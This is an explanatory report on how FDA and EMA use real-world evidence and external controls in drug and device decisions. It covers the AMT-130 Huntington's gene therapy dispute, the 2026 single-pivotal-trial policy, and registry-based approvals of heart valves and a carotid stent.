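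The concept paper sets out EMA's plan for guidance on external controls. EMA acknowledges that Europe lacks specific guidance on them, although the agency published a paper on single-arm trials in 2024. The planned guidance will define an external control and set minimum requirements for using one as either main or supporting evidence. EMA plans for its medicines committee to discuss a draft in the last quarter of 2026, with a three-month public consultation and adoption by the second quarter of 2027.

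### Treatments for one patient or a handful

Some genetic treatments suit so few people that even a single-arm trial of ordinary size is impossible. FDA's draft *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), issued in February, describes how companies might show that such treatments work. In June FDA's website still marked it as a draft and "not for implementation". The draft deals mainly with genome editing and RNA-based drugs, according to Xtalks, a life-sciences news site.

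Under the FDA's draft guidance, a company must identify a specific genetic, cellular or molecular abnormality clearly connected with the disease, and its treatment must act directly on that abnormality or close to it (AABB, *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies*, 2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes a November 2025 article by FDA officials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* as the draft's forerunner. The officials also wanted a well-characterised natural history of the disease in untreated patients, confirmation that the treatment had hit its target, and clinical improvement.

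The untreated patients are in effect an external control, so the framework still has the problems described above. Evidence about the mechanism can make up for some of the missing data. If a child has a mutation that stops the liver clearing ammonia, and ammonia falls after doctors correct the mutation, the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. But a successful edit proves only that the treatment reached its target. If untreated children with the same mutation range from mildly to severely ill, one treated child who does well might have done well without treatment.

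The draft changes the kind of evidence that FDA may accept as substantial when a randomised trial is infeasible. McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* points out that it does not create a new approval route or lower the legal standard. Companies still need substantial evidence of effectiveness.

### Two drugs that FDA accepted

Blinatumomab treats B-cell acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. All the patients in its main single-arm trial had relapsed or had not responded to earlier treatment. About 42% of them (95% confidence interval 34% to 49%) had a complete remission with at least partial recovery of blood counts, above the 30% threshold the company had set. The rate was about 24% among earlier patients on standard chemotherapy, weighted to resemble those in the trial.

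FDA granted blinatumomab accelerated approval in December 2014. Under this route, FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease based on an early measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, and the company normally has to confirm the benefit afterwards. The randomised TOWER trial confirmed it in 405 patients, with median survival of 7.7 months on blinatumomab and 4.0 months on chemotherapy. Remission rates, on a slightly broader definition, were 44% and 25%. The comparison with the external control had therefore predicted the randomised result well.

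Cerliponase alfa replaces an enzyme missing in CLN2 disease, which takes away children's ability to walk and talk, usually from about the age of three. The FDA approved it in April 2017 based on a single-arm trial of about two dozen children, who were compared with a natural-history cohort of 42 untreated children. On a six-point scale of movement and language, the treated children lost an average of 0.27 points every 48 weeks, compared with 2.12 for the untreated children. No randomised trial has tested this result, but an unrecorded difference between the groups would have to be extreme to produce an almost eightfold gap in a disease that progresses so predictably. Although the scale also measured language, the original approval covered only slowing the loss of walking.

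### The dispute over AMT-130

Huntington's disease is a harder case because it progresses more slowly and less uniformly than CLN2 disease. This inherited brain disease gradually destroys control of movement, thinking and independence. Surgeons deliver AMT-130, a gene therapy from the Dutch company uniQure, once, directly into the brain, to lower production of the protein that causes the damage. uniQure (2026) describes two early trials. The American trial randomised 26 people, 16 to a low or high dose and ten to sham surgery. Four of the ten received the drug about a year later. The European trial gave the drug to all 13 participants.

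In September 2025 uniQure reported that the high dose of its gene therapy for Huntington's had slowed the disease by 75% over three years, as measured by cUHDRS, which combines ratings of movement, thinking and daily function. According to Fierce Biotech's *uniQure's ballyhooed gene therapy for Huntington's hits FDA roadblock*, the figure came from 12 of the 17 high-dose patients. The comparison group came from Enroll-HD, a large observational study, through propensity score matching.

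uniQure expected to apply for accelerated approval on this evidence. Its chief executive told NeurologyLive (2025) that FDA had agreed in November 2024 that the external comparison might serve as the main basis of an application. A year later FDA no longer agreed. In minutes that uniQure received by March 2026, FDA strongly recommended a randomised, double-blind trial with sham surgery. A senior FDA official, speaking anonymously to reporters that week, denied that the agency had ever promised to accept the comparison, according to BioSpace's *FDA Official Fires Back at UniQure, Doubles Down on Sham-Controlled Trial*.

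The official did not dispute the 75% figure but objected to the idea that "those people are a fair comparator", Erman and Singh reported for Reuters. People who have had brain surgery may expect to improve, which can affect how they perform on tests and how doctors rate them. Enroll-HD participants had no such expectation. The official also pointed to the sham-surgery group. At 12 months, the randomised comparison showed no benefit, while the external comparison did, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *FDA rejects uniQure Huntington's gene therapy AMT-130, demands randomised trial*. FDA also had in mind the precedent of tominersen, another drug aimed at the same protein, which had looked promising in early studies but failed in a placebo-controlled trial in 2021.

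Ten sham patients followed for one year are too few to exclude a useful effect in a slow disease, so the official went too far in calling the earlier randomised result "stone cold negative" and AMT-130 a "failed product". But the discrepancy matters, because if the sham patients also did better than matched people in Enroll-HD, some of the apparent benefit came from something other than the drug. Differences in the brain are another possible explanation. uniQure is now testing the high dose in people whose striatum, the region the drug targets, is smaller than that of its earlier participants. Matching can account for the size of that region only if the comparison data include brain scans.

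uniQure replied that its data were strong and that a sham operation was hard to justify, since patients would spend up to 12 hours under anaesthesia and have a shallow hole drilled in the skull. The official answered that FDA wanted only one to three nicks in the scalp, under about 30 minutes of anaesthesia. The Huntington's Disease Society of America objected to the delay itself. Two years in a control group are years of irreversible damage, it argued, and some patients might be too ill to benefit by the time they received the drug.

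In June 2026 FDA reversed its position and told uniQure that the three-year analysis could be the main basis for accelerated approval. Bell (2026), in *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA*, connects this with the departures of FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who had run its centre for biological products. FDA refused and then accepted an application based on the same analysis within about three months, so the change reflects a different judgement about external controls more than new evidence. BioCentury, in *uniQure reversal puts natural-history controls back in play for rare neuro* (2026), expects other companies working on rare diseases to cite the reversal.

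uniQure applied to both FDA and MHRA in early September. On 29 September uniQure published new results for the high dose, using a more recent version of the Enroll-HD data. TFC, in the last column, is a scale of everyday abilities such as working and handling money.

| Comparison | Slowing on cUHDRS | Slowing on TFC |
|---|---|---|
| Three years, 15 patients, updated control | 80% (p = 0.005) | 67% (p = 0.011) |
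| Four years, 12 patients, updated control | 44% (p = 0.144) | 61% (p = 0.008) |
| Four years, 12 patients, earlier control | 54% (p = 0.041) | 68% (p = 0.001) |

The four-year cUHDRS result is statistically significant with one version of the control data but not with the other. uniQure presented the less favourable version as its main analysis and argues that it understates the benefit. By year four, 53% of the control data were missing, and the people who had dropped out had been getting worse faster than those who stayed. The control group's recorded decline fits this explanation. It was 1.39 points after three years, or about 0.46 a year, but only 1.61 after four, and Huntington's disease does not normally slow down like that.

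Missing controls do not explain the whole change, however. The treated patients' average loss also rose, from 0.28 points at three years to 0.90 at four, although three of the 15 patients had not yet reached the later date. If the control group had kept losing 0.46 points a year, the four-year slowing would still be only about 51%. The low-dose patients lost 1.94 points in four years, more than the external controls matched to the high-dose group. uniQure takes the gap between the doses as a sign that the drug works. The low-dose result could also mean that the external controls declined unusually slowly, or that 12 patients are too few for a reliable average.

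FDA accepted the application for review in November and set a target decision date of 1 May 2027, according to *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* on HDBuzz, a news site written by Huntington's researchers. FDA tentatively plans to hold a public meeting of outside advisers first. uniQure is preparing a confirmatory trial of about 200 people, with TFC over three years as the main measure. About two-thirds will receive AMT-130 and the rest standard care, without sham surgery. Everyone in the trial will therefore know who had the operation, so the official's objection about patients' expectations will also apply to its results.

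## How have drug regulators come to accept real-world evidence?

FDA refused and then accepted the external comparison for AMT-130 under the same legal test, which requires substantial evidence of effectiveness. Congress created the test in 1962 and made the most important amendment to it in 1997. Most other changes have been in how FDA applies it.

### From two trials to one

Early US federal law required little more from drug companies than accurate labels (1906) and safety (1938) (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026, *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*). In the years before 1962, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which also required "adequate and well-controlled investigations" showing that a drug works. The FDA usually interpreted the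 plural "investigations" to mean at least two trials.

In 1997 Congress allowed FDA to accept one such investigation together with "confirmatory evidence", if FDA finds the combination sufficient. Congress did not define confirmatory evidence, and a company can obtain it before or after the investigation.

FDA was already relying less often on two trials before it turned to real-world evidence. Narayan and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the share of new drugs with at least two pivotal trials, the trials on which FDA mainly bases its decision, fell from about 81% in the mid-1990s to about 53% in 2015–2017. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval*, which covered 273 drugs from three periods between 1995 and 2017, found that the trials also became less rigorous in design, although they lasted longer.

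In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress told FDA to set up a programme to evaluate the use of real-world evidence to help support a new indication for a drug already on the market and to help meet requirements for studies after approval. FDA had two years to produce a framework and five to produce draft guidance. Congress did not change the substantial-evidence test, so a company that uses health records must still meet the same standard as one that runs a trial.

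FDA published the framework for its real-world evidence programme in 2018. Since then, the programme has included guidance for companies, oversight by senior staff to keep decisions consistent, and research projects on data and methods, according to FDA's *Public Workshop on Optimizing the Use of Real-World Evidence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2024). When a company submits real-world evidence, FDA's reviewers consider whether the data suit the question, whether the study design can answer it and whether the researchers followed FDA's rules for conducting studies. Motiur Rahman, an FDA epidemiologist, described these criteria at a meeting in May (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA official offers examples of RWE being used to secure drug approval*).

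In late 2021, as the five-year deadline approached, the FDA issued its first four draft guidance documents on real-world data. It has since finalised all four, but two later documents on study design were still drafts in June 2026.

| Subject of the guidance | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| General use of real-world data and evidence | Final, August 2023 |
| Registries | Final, December 2023 |
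| Formats for submitting the data | Final, December 2023 |
| Electronic health records and insurance claims | Final, July 2024 |
| Externally controlled trials | Draft, February 2023 |
| Non-interventional studies | Draft, March 2024 |

The final documents mostly concern whether data are relevant and reliable. Data are relevant if they include the treatments, outcomes and patient characteristics that the study needs, and reliable if they are accurate, complete and traceable to their source. Companies have less settled advice on how to compare treated and untreated patients fairly, though confounding and immortal time can bias these comparisons. The M14 guideline gives some of this advice, but it formally covers only safety studies.

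### One trial as the default

In February 2026 two FDA leaders, Vinay Prasad and Marty Makary, went further than the 1997 amendment required by announcing that FDA would by default require one adequate and well-controlled study plus confirmatory evidence for a new drug. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) gives examples of confirmatory evidence: the drug's mechanism, results in a related disease, animal studies, drugs of the same class, real-world evidence or a second trial.

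The usual argument for two trials is statistical. A trial has a 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring a drug that does nothing, if it uses the conventional threshold. The chance that two independent trials both do so is

0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 0.0625%

That is about 6 in 10,000 instead of 250 in 10,000. A single trial can offer the same protection with a threshold of 0.0625% instead of 2.5%, though it would usually need many more patients.

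A regulator also needs to know how many of the drugs that pass are useless, which depends on how many of the drugs tested work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, and a trial detects an effective drug 90% of the time. Suppose also that real-world studies give favourable results for 90% of effective drugs and, because of confounding, for 30% of useless ones.

| Evidence required | If 100 of the 1,000 drugs work | If 500 of the 1,000 drugs work |
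|---|---|---|
| One trial | 90 effective and 22.5 useless drugs pass (20% useless) | 450 effective and 12.5 useless drugs pass (2.7% useless) |
| Two trials | 81 effective and 0.6 useless drugs pass (0.7% useless) | 405 effective and 0.3 useless drugs pass (0.08% useless) |
| One trial and a favourable real-world study | 81 effective and 6.75 useless drugs pass (7.7% useless) | 405 effective and 3.75 useless drugs pass (0.9% useless) |

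Prasad and Makary mainly argue that drug development has moved towards the right-hand column. Researchers now often know what a drug does in the body before a large trial begins, so fewer of the drugs they test are useless. Their example is the leukaemia drug imatinib, which FDA approved in 2001 on the basis of blood counts. Its mechanism was well understood, and deaths from the disease later fell sharply across the United States. But imatinib is an easy case, because a second trial matters more when a drug has a modest effect and nobody fully understands the disease.

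The table also shows why the kind of confirmatory evidence matters. The 30% figure is invented, and the true figure would vary with the disease and the data. But a real-world study gives less protection than a second trial unless it is just as unlikely to make a useless drug look effective.

Prasad and Makary also point out that several trials can all mislead if they use a poor comparator or a doubtful outcome. They are right, because multiplying the two probabilities assumes that only chance can produce a false result. But this is a better argument for giving the second trial a different design than for dropping it. They add that FDA staff could examine one trial more closely than two, and that each pivotal trial costs an estimated $30 million to $150 million.

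### Objections to the new default

Several former officials objected to the way FDA announced the policy. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asked who had taken part in the decision, what data it was based on and whether FDA had consulted regulators abroad, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. Richard Pazdur, who had briefly headed FDA's drug centre, said the policy and its handling were among his reasons for leaving the agency. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, thought the factors listed in the journal article announcing the policy were reasonable, but that the format was too short to clarify them all. He noted that many of the large heart trials he had worked on essentially met the statistical standard of two trials.

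Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer official, objected on scientific grounds in BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* that even one large trial may not reveal all the benefits and risks of a drug for diabetes or high cholesterol, which millions of people may take. Confirmatory evidence that the drug works would not resolve this objection, because a second trial also provides more patients in whom to look for harm.

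Prasad and Makary did keep exceptions, so FDA may still require another trial if a drug's mechanism is vague, if the outcome is short-term or only a laboratory measure, or if the first trial has a weakness. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that FDA would probably still want two trials for common diseases. He thought the main change was that FDA now has to justify asking for a second trial, whereas companies used to have to justify running only one.

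The policy also describes what FDA was already doing for most new drugs. Narayan and colleagues reviewed every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024.

| | 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of trials per approval | 3.41 | 1.39 |
| Approvals with three or more trials | 59.1% | 5.6% |

In 2024, 69.4% of approvals rested on one trial. AgencyIQ, a regulatory analysis firm that BioSpace cites, puts the figure at 66%.

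The fall in the average is hard to interpret. Narayan and colleagues counted both the trials FDA used directly and closely related studies it cited, so their numbers are not comparable with earlier counts of pivotal trials. They also had less time to find studies of the most recent drugs, which may exaggerate the decline. Cancer and rare diseases, where single trials are common, may account for a larger share of recent approvals. The study cannot show that the Cures Act caused the change or that patients came to harm, and it did not measure the use of real-world evidence.

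### The formal guidance that followed

In June 2026, the FDA published formal draft guidance on substantial evidence of effectiveness, revising a 2019 draft. Companies had until 22 September to comment, according to Goodwin's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins interprets the new draft as confirming that one trial plus confirmatory evidence is the default (*FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026).

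But the draft gives real-world evidence a smaller role than the February article suggested. In FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a company with a single trial normally has two options:

- It can combine an ordinary well-controlled trial with strong confirmatory evidence. FDA generally expects this to come from other well-controlled trials, of the same drug in a closely related disease or of similar drugs.
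- It can run a "highly persuasive" trial, with an important outcome such as death, convincing statistics and little missing data. The early research that justified starting the trial may then be enough confirmation.

The draft discusses real-world data mainly in a later part, on flexibility for diseases that are severe, rare or lack good treatments. FDA's example is a randomised trial in which a drug greatly improves survival. A registry showing that untreated patients usually die quickly could confirm that the trial's control group was typical. This is a modest use of the registry, because the trial already has a randomised control group for comparison. A separate draft from 2023 lists real-world data among seven kinds of confirmatory evidence, according to Citeline's *Real-World Data Or Studies Of Competitor Drugs Can Serve As Confirmatory Evidence*.

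FDA also adopts the reasoning behind the right-hand column of the table. It may ask a single trial to meet a stricter threshold than the conventional 2.5% if the disease and the drug's mechanism are poorly understood. FDA confirms in a footnote that an observational study can count as an adequate and well-controlled investigation, so real-world evidence could provide the main study as well as the confirmatory evidence, although this has rarely happened.

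### How often companies succeed with it

From 2016 to December 2025, FDA counted 35 drugs, biological products or vaccines with real-world evidence in their applications, and more than 250 such device authorisations. FDA authorises far more devices than drugs, so these totals do not show how often applications of either type included real-world evidence. The totals also include applications in which the evidence may not have affected the decision.

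Walker's *FDA releases latest figures on real-world evidence use in regulatory submissions* gives recent annual figures that show more use of real-world evidence in submissions to the FDA's drug centre, but from a low starting point. The FDA's centre for biological products handles vaccines and gene therapies, among other products.

| Financial year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study protocols sent to the drug centre | 10 | 11 | 31 |
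| Study protocols sent to the biologics centre | 4 | 15 | 8 |
| Applications on which the drug centre acted | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Applications on which the biologics centre acted | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In 2025, 24 of the 31 protocols were for studies that companies had to do for FDA after approval. Only four were meant to support products not yet on the market.

Of the ten applications in 2025, FDA approved five, and real-world evidence contributed to four of those approvals. It declined to approve four others in their existing form and refused to accept one for review. The published figures do not show whether weak real-world evidence was the reason for any of these refusals.

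In talks over industry fees in November 2025, company representatives told FDA that fewer of its review divisions were using real-world evidence than they had expected, according to minutes published by FDA (2025). FDA answered that acceptance depends on the data and on whether their limitations rule them out. It wanted to continue a programme that gives companies early advice on such studies, but the companies doubted that this would lead to wider use. The programme's current application deadline is 31 March 2027, according to Becaris Publishing's *FDA invites sponsors to seek early RWE advice*.

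### What the data contributed to each decision

FDA publishes two lists of examples, the drug centre's list and *CBER Biological Product Approvals that Used Real-World Evidence*, which together describe 22 decisions. In ten of them, the real-world data provided an outside comparison for patients who had all received the product. RCT-DUPLICATE tested its methods on insurance claims, which are not listed as a source in any of the 22 entries. The evidence on how well emulations match trials is therefore of little use in judging the kind of study that FDA has most often accepted.

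The other decisions are more varied. These five come from FDA's two lists:

| Product and use | What the real-world data contributed | What FDA already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Tacrolimus (Prograf), lung transplants | The main study of effectiveness, from a registry | Randomised trials in other organ transplants |
| Abatacept (Orencia), to prevent a complication of stem cell transplants | Evidence for patients whose donor was a slightly worse match | A randomised trial in patients with matched donors |
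| Acetylcysteine (Acetadote), for paracetamol overdose | Comparison of a two-bag infusion with the older three-bag one | The drug worked when given in three bags |
| Lacosamide (Vimpat), for epilepsy in children | Safety of a larger starting dose | Effectiveness, from existing data |
| Zostavax, a shingles vaccine | How well protection lasted, from a health system's records | The vaccine was already on the market |

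In each case, FDA used the data to answer a limited question about a product it already knew well.

Tacrolimus is the strongest example of a drug whose main evidence was an observational study. Doctors were already giving it to most lung transplant patients to prevent rejection, so a trial that withheld it would have been unethical. The company, Astellas, instead used a national registry of all US lung transplants, with deaths added from Social Security records. Astellas (2021) reports results for patients who had a first lung transplant between 1999 and 2017 and left hospital alive. All of these patients took tacrolimus with a second drug.

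| Second drug | Patients | Transplant still working one year after discharge |
|---|---|---|
| Mycophenolate, adults | 15,478 | 90.9% |
| Mycophenolate, children | 450 | 91.7% |
| Azathioprine, adults | 4,263 | 90.8% |
| Azathioprine, children | 72 | 84.7% |

All of these groups took tacrolimus, so comparing them does not show the drug's effect. FDA compared their results with the known outcomes of transplants in patients who receive little or no treatment against rejection, and found a "dramatic improvement". Starting follow-up at discharge makes the drug look better than it is, because it leaves out patients who died in hospital. But this bias would have to be enormous to explain the result. Even if 20% of adults had died before discharge, about 73% would still have had a working transplant a year later (0.8 × 90.9%).

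The registry could not separate the effect of tacrolimus from that of the drugs taken with it, so FDA relied on published trials to do this. It used the randomised trials in other organs as confirmatory evidence. Prasad and Makary's article describes the opposite arrangement, in which a trial is the main study and real-world evidence may confirm it. Rahman also said the application succeeded partly because the company supplied patient-level data and its analysis code, which allowed FDA to repeat the analysis itself.

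Palbociclib (Ibrance), which blocks proteins that help hormone-sensitive breast cancers grow, needed less support from real-world data because randomised trials had already tested it in women. In one trial of 666 women, the median time before the cancer grew or the patient died was 24.8 months with palbociclib and 14.5 months without it. About 1% of people with breast cancer are men, too few for a trial of that size to be practical. In April 2019 FDA extended the approval to men after Pfizer submitted insurance claims, electronic health records and reports from its own safety database.

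The records covered only a few dozen men on palbociclib and could not have proved that it works. Some of the men's tumours responded, and there was no sign of unexpected harm. The case for approval depended mostly on the trials in women and on the similarity of the disease in men. FDA's June 2026 draft describes this kind of reasoning in general terms. Under the draft, a company can extend a drug's known effectiveness to a related group of patients without a new well-controlled trial when the science justifies it.

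The evidence for leucovorin was much thinner. Leucovorin is a form of folate that doctors have long used to limit the side effects of a cancer drug. In cerebral folate deficiency, too little folate reaches the brain, which can cause seizures, developmental delay and problems with movement. In September 2025 FDA announced that it was moving to approve leucovorin for this condition. Its own staff had reviewed literature published from 2009 to 2024, including case reports with individual details on just over 40 patients.

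The mechanism supports the decision, because leucovorin can enter the brain by a different route when the usual one fails. The case reports are weak evidence, because doctors are more likely to publish a case when the patient improves, and 40 published successes could come from a much larger number of treated patients. FDA's regulation also does not accept isolated case reports as evidence of effectiveness. The decision is therefore defensible only if the reports, taken together, show improvements that untreated patients almost never have. Officials announced the decision alongside claims about autism, a far more common and varied condition. The case reports cannot show that leucovorin works for autism in general.

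### Comparisons that regulators rejected

FDA can reject real-world evidence and still approve the drug. In 2019 Karyopharm sought approval for selinexor, a drug for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. It compared survival in its single-arm trial with survival among patients in Flatiron Health's records. FDA's reviewers concluded that the groups were not comparable and raised concerns including selection bias and immortal time bias. In July FDA granted accelerated approval because the cancer had responded in about a quarter of the trial patients. Myeloma rarely shrinks without treatment, so FDA could interpret that result without the Flatiron comparison.

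In 2018, EMA refused to approve eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that gradually destroys boys' muscles. The main study had only 12 patients and compared the drug with a placebo for just 24 weeks, over which there was no meaningful difference in how far they could walk. The company then compared treated boys with earlier, untreated patients over a longer period, but EMA's medicines committee found the methods unsatisfactory. FDA had granted the drug accelerated approval in 2016 because it slightly increased the muscle protein that the boys lack.

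Boys with Duchenne lose the ability to walk at different ages, and how far they walk in a test depends partly on effort. A moderate difference between treated boys and earlier patients could therefore have several explanations. The outcome of a lung transplant without effective treatment against rejection is far more predictable, so an improvement is easier to attribute to the drug.

### Must FDA see each patient's record?

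For years FDA expected companies to submit patient-level data with any real-world evidence. Many owners of large databases will not release such data, or cannot because of privacy rules and contracts. In December 2025 FDA dropped the requirement for certain device applications and said it would consider a similar change for drugs.

So far FDA has not agreed to accept real-world evidence without patient-level data in drug and biologic applications. In 2026 it asked for ideas on how companies could submit these data more effectively, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on addressing patient-level data challenges for RWD/RWE*.

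Much of the public discussion confuses removing patients' names with replacing their individual records with totals. A company can remove names and other identifying details and still provide a separate record for each patient. FDA can then check who was eligible, move the start of follow-up or adjust for another characteristic. If the company provides only totals, FDA can do few of these checks, and the biases that make these studies unreliable can stay hidden. In the earlier example of a 15-point gain, a reviewer who saw only the registry's overall survival rate could not have found the error.

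### The European approach

EMA's guidance has also allowed applications with one pivotal trial since 2001, provided that the results are unusually convincing. Pitts worries that other regulators might follow FDA in lowering their standards, which for EMA would mean accepting single trials more readily than it already does.

In 2025, EMA adopted a reflection paper on non-interventional studies that use real-world data. It separates descriptive studies, which measure things such as how many people have a disease or take a drug, from studies that estimate a treatment's effect. For the second kind, EMA recommends target trial emulation and asks researchers to check first whether the data can answer the question. The paper offers advice on methods and does not create a new route to approval.

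The larger difference is that EMA also commissions studies itself. Through DARWIN EU, a network it launched in 2022, it can put a question to hospitals, registries and other holders of health data in many European countries. The process has four steps:

1. EMA or another public authority asks a question, such as how often doctors prescribe a drug to pregnant women.
2. The network's coordinating centre in Rotterdam writes a protocol and one set of analysis code.
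3. Each data holder runs the code on its own records, which it has already converted to a common format.
4. The data holders return only summary results, and the coordinating centre compiles them.

Patient records stay at the institutions that hold them, so EMA has no direct access to them. But it can have the analysis changed and run again, which FDA cannot do when a company submits only totals. EMA also has no product to sell, so it has less reason than a company to choose the analysis with the most favourable result.

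Most DARWIN EU studies have been descriptive. They have helped EMA's committees judge how common a disease is, how doctors use a medicine and whether a safety warning has changed prescribing. Confounding matters much less for these questions than for estimates of a treatment's effect.

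## How is real-world evidence used for medical devices?

FDA published its first guidance on real-world evidence for devices in August 2017, about four years before its first drafts for drugs. According to Citeline's *Applying Real-World Device Data*, the agency already accepted then that such evidence could support a new device or a new use if the company controlled for bias.

Devices have a head start over drugs in the use of real-world evidence partly because the legal test for devices is more flexible. A registry study can be the main evidence for a device, whereas for a drug it would usually only corroborate a trial.

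Devices also change more often than drugs. In December 2018 FDA approved the SAPIEN 3 Ultra heart valve. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* describes the valve as a "design iteration" of the SAPIEN 3, and another version followed. If every version needed its own trial with five years of follow-up, many would report on valves that hospitals no longer used. A registry can follow each version as hospitals adopt it.

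Blinding is also harder in device trials than in drug trials. Surgeons know which implant they are using, and patients often know which operation they had, so many device trials lack the blinding that drug trials usually have. This makes a registry study look less inferior to a trial, although only the trial assigns patients at random.

Implants are usually well documented. Two American medical societies run the TVT Registry, in which hospitals use standard forms to record heart valves implanted through a catheter. The operation gives each patient a clear time zero, and patients can't miss doses as they can with a drug. But doctors still choose who receives an implant, so confounding by indication remains.

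### Relevant and reliable data

FDA replaced the 2017 guidance in December 2025 with *Use of Real-World Evidence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Medical Devices* (2025). The new recommendations are not binding and do not change the legal test. As with drugs, a company has to show that its data are relevant and reliable.

To be relevant, the data should reflect current medical practice and represent the American patients who would use the device. They should also show which device each patient received, but an insurance claim may show that a patient received a hip implant without showing which model. FDA therefore encourages companies to use data that include the device identifier, a code for the manufacturer and model.

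The records must also cover the places where complications are diagnosed. Patients may travel to a specialist hospital for an operation but go to a nearer one in an emergency, so the specialist hospital's records could miss serious harms. Linking records from several hospitals helps, but one patient may then appear more than once. FDA wants companies to choose their linkage method in advance and explain how they resolved duplicate and contradictory records.

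Reliability depends on how the data were collected and checked. FDA considers whether hospitals used the same definitions, how much information is missing and whether anyone audited the records. Companies should decide beforehand how much missing data would be unacceptable, and document every change to the data from the first version they received.

FDA treats sample size as part of reliability, and matching patients can exclude much of a large database from the analysis. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients received the device. If the analyst matches each of them to one patient who did not, the analysis drops the other 800 patients, or about 89% of those who did not receive the device.

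### Design, documentation and permission

The FDA does not favour one study design. Companies may compare a single group with a fixed target, compare two groups from a registry, or run a randomised trial that uses routinely collected data. As with drug studies, they should finalise the protocol before seeing any outcomes.

The protocol should define each item both as a medical concept and as a rule for finding it in the data. For a heart attack, the rule might require one diagnosis code or two. Requiring two could remove many false diagnoses but also miss real heart attacks, so FDA suggests testing important rules against a better source, such as medical charts. FDA also asks for a diagram of the assumed causes and effects, which helps analysts avoid adjusting for something the device changed. The final report should include the company's assessment of the data's relevance and reliability.

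Some studies also need an investigational device exemption (IDE), which allows a company to ship a device for research before FDA has authorised it for the use under study. Whether a study needs one depends mainly on whether it changes patients' care. A company does not need to apply to analyse old hospital records of its implant, even if some doctors used the implant for purposes FDA had not approved. It also does not need to apply to collect new records while doctors treat patients as usual. But it must apply if the implant could cause serious harm and a protocol determines who receives it for a new use and how doctors follow them up, even if the data on later outcomes come from insurance claims. Rules on ethics review and the protection of participants may apply in all these cases.

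### Heart valves inside heart valves

These rules let companies learn from unapproved uses that doctors have already tried. FDA's *Examples of Real-World Evidence Used in Medical Device Regulatory Decisions* (2026) describes 73 authorisations, several of them for heart valves. FDA selected only successful applications in which the real-world data mattered, so the examples cannot show how often such evidence fails. When FDA published an earlier set, Mullen (2021) wrote in *FDA Releases Examples of Real-World Evidence Used in Medical Device Decision Making* that it was not always clear why FDA accepted or rejected this evidence.

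A doctor can replace a diseased aortic valve by threading a collapsible one through an artery. If the new valve fails, the patient may have open-heart surgery or receive a second catheter valve inside the first. Doctors were already placing SAPIEN 3 valves inside failed catheter valves before the FDA approved this use, and the TVT Registry recorded the results. The manufacturer, Edwards Lifesciences, analysed deaths, strokes, valve function and symptoms over one year in 263 of these patients, who were treated at 138 hospitals between 2015 and 2018. The analysis had no control group.

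Japan's regulator, PMDA, compared results from the same registry with two outside benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Catheter valve placed inside a failing surgical valve, in the TVT Registry | 2.8% at 30 days, 10.0% at one year |
| Surgery to replace a failed catheter valve, in published studies | 11.8% in hospital; 17.1% in hospital or within 30 days |

PMDA judged the results of placing one catheter valve inside another to be clinically comparable and acceptable. The benchmarks suggest that the procedure is a reasonable option for people who face a high risk from surgery. They do not show that it is safer than surgery, because surgeons may operate on patients with infected valves, who are more likely to die.

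FDA approved the use for such patients in September 2020. It also required Edwards to follow everyone in the registry who had the procedure over the next three years and track them through Medicare claims for up to ten years. In August 2025 FDA approved the same use for Medtronic's Evolut valves, based on 740 registry patients who had received one. Medtronic linked 588 of them to Medicare data to find more deaths and extend follow-up, which left about a fifth without this additional data.

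Edwards combined data from 452 registry patients and 50 patients in a single-arm trial to evaluate another use of SAPIEN 3, inside a failing surgical mitral valve. All were at intermediate risk from surgery. The company compared their rates of death and stroke with fixed targets agreed for the study, called performance goals. *One-Year Outcomes of Transseptal Mitral Valve-in-Valve* reports that none of the 50 trial patients died or had a stroke within a year. But no deaths among 50 people is statistically compatible with a true death rate of up to about 7%, so adding the registry patients made the estimate much more precise.

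Edwards also tested how bad the missing outcomes would have had to be to change the conclusion. Suppose 45 of 450 patients with known outcomes had died, another 50 had missing outcomes, and the goal was a death rate below 15%. The result would miss the goal only if at least 30 of those 50 had died. The FDA approved this use in May 2024.

### A stent compared with surgery

The ENROUTE stent holds open a narrowed artery in the neck to reduce the risk of stroke. FDA had approved it for patients at high risk from surgery, and the manufacturer, Silk Road Medical, wanted to extend the approval to patients at standard risk. The company used registries run by the Society for Vascular Surgery to compare 5,066 stent patients with 15,198 patients who had surgery, matching three surgical patients to each stent patient by propensity score. The main outcome was death, stroke or heart attack within 30 days,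 or a later stroke on the treated side within a year. FDA judged the evidence sufficient and approved the wider use in April 2022.

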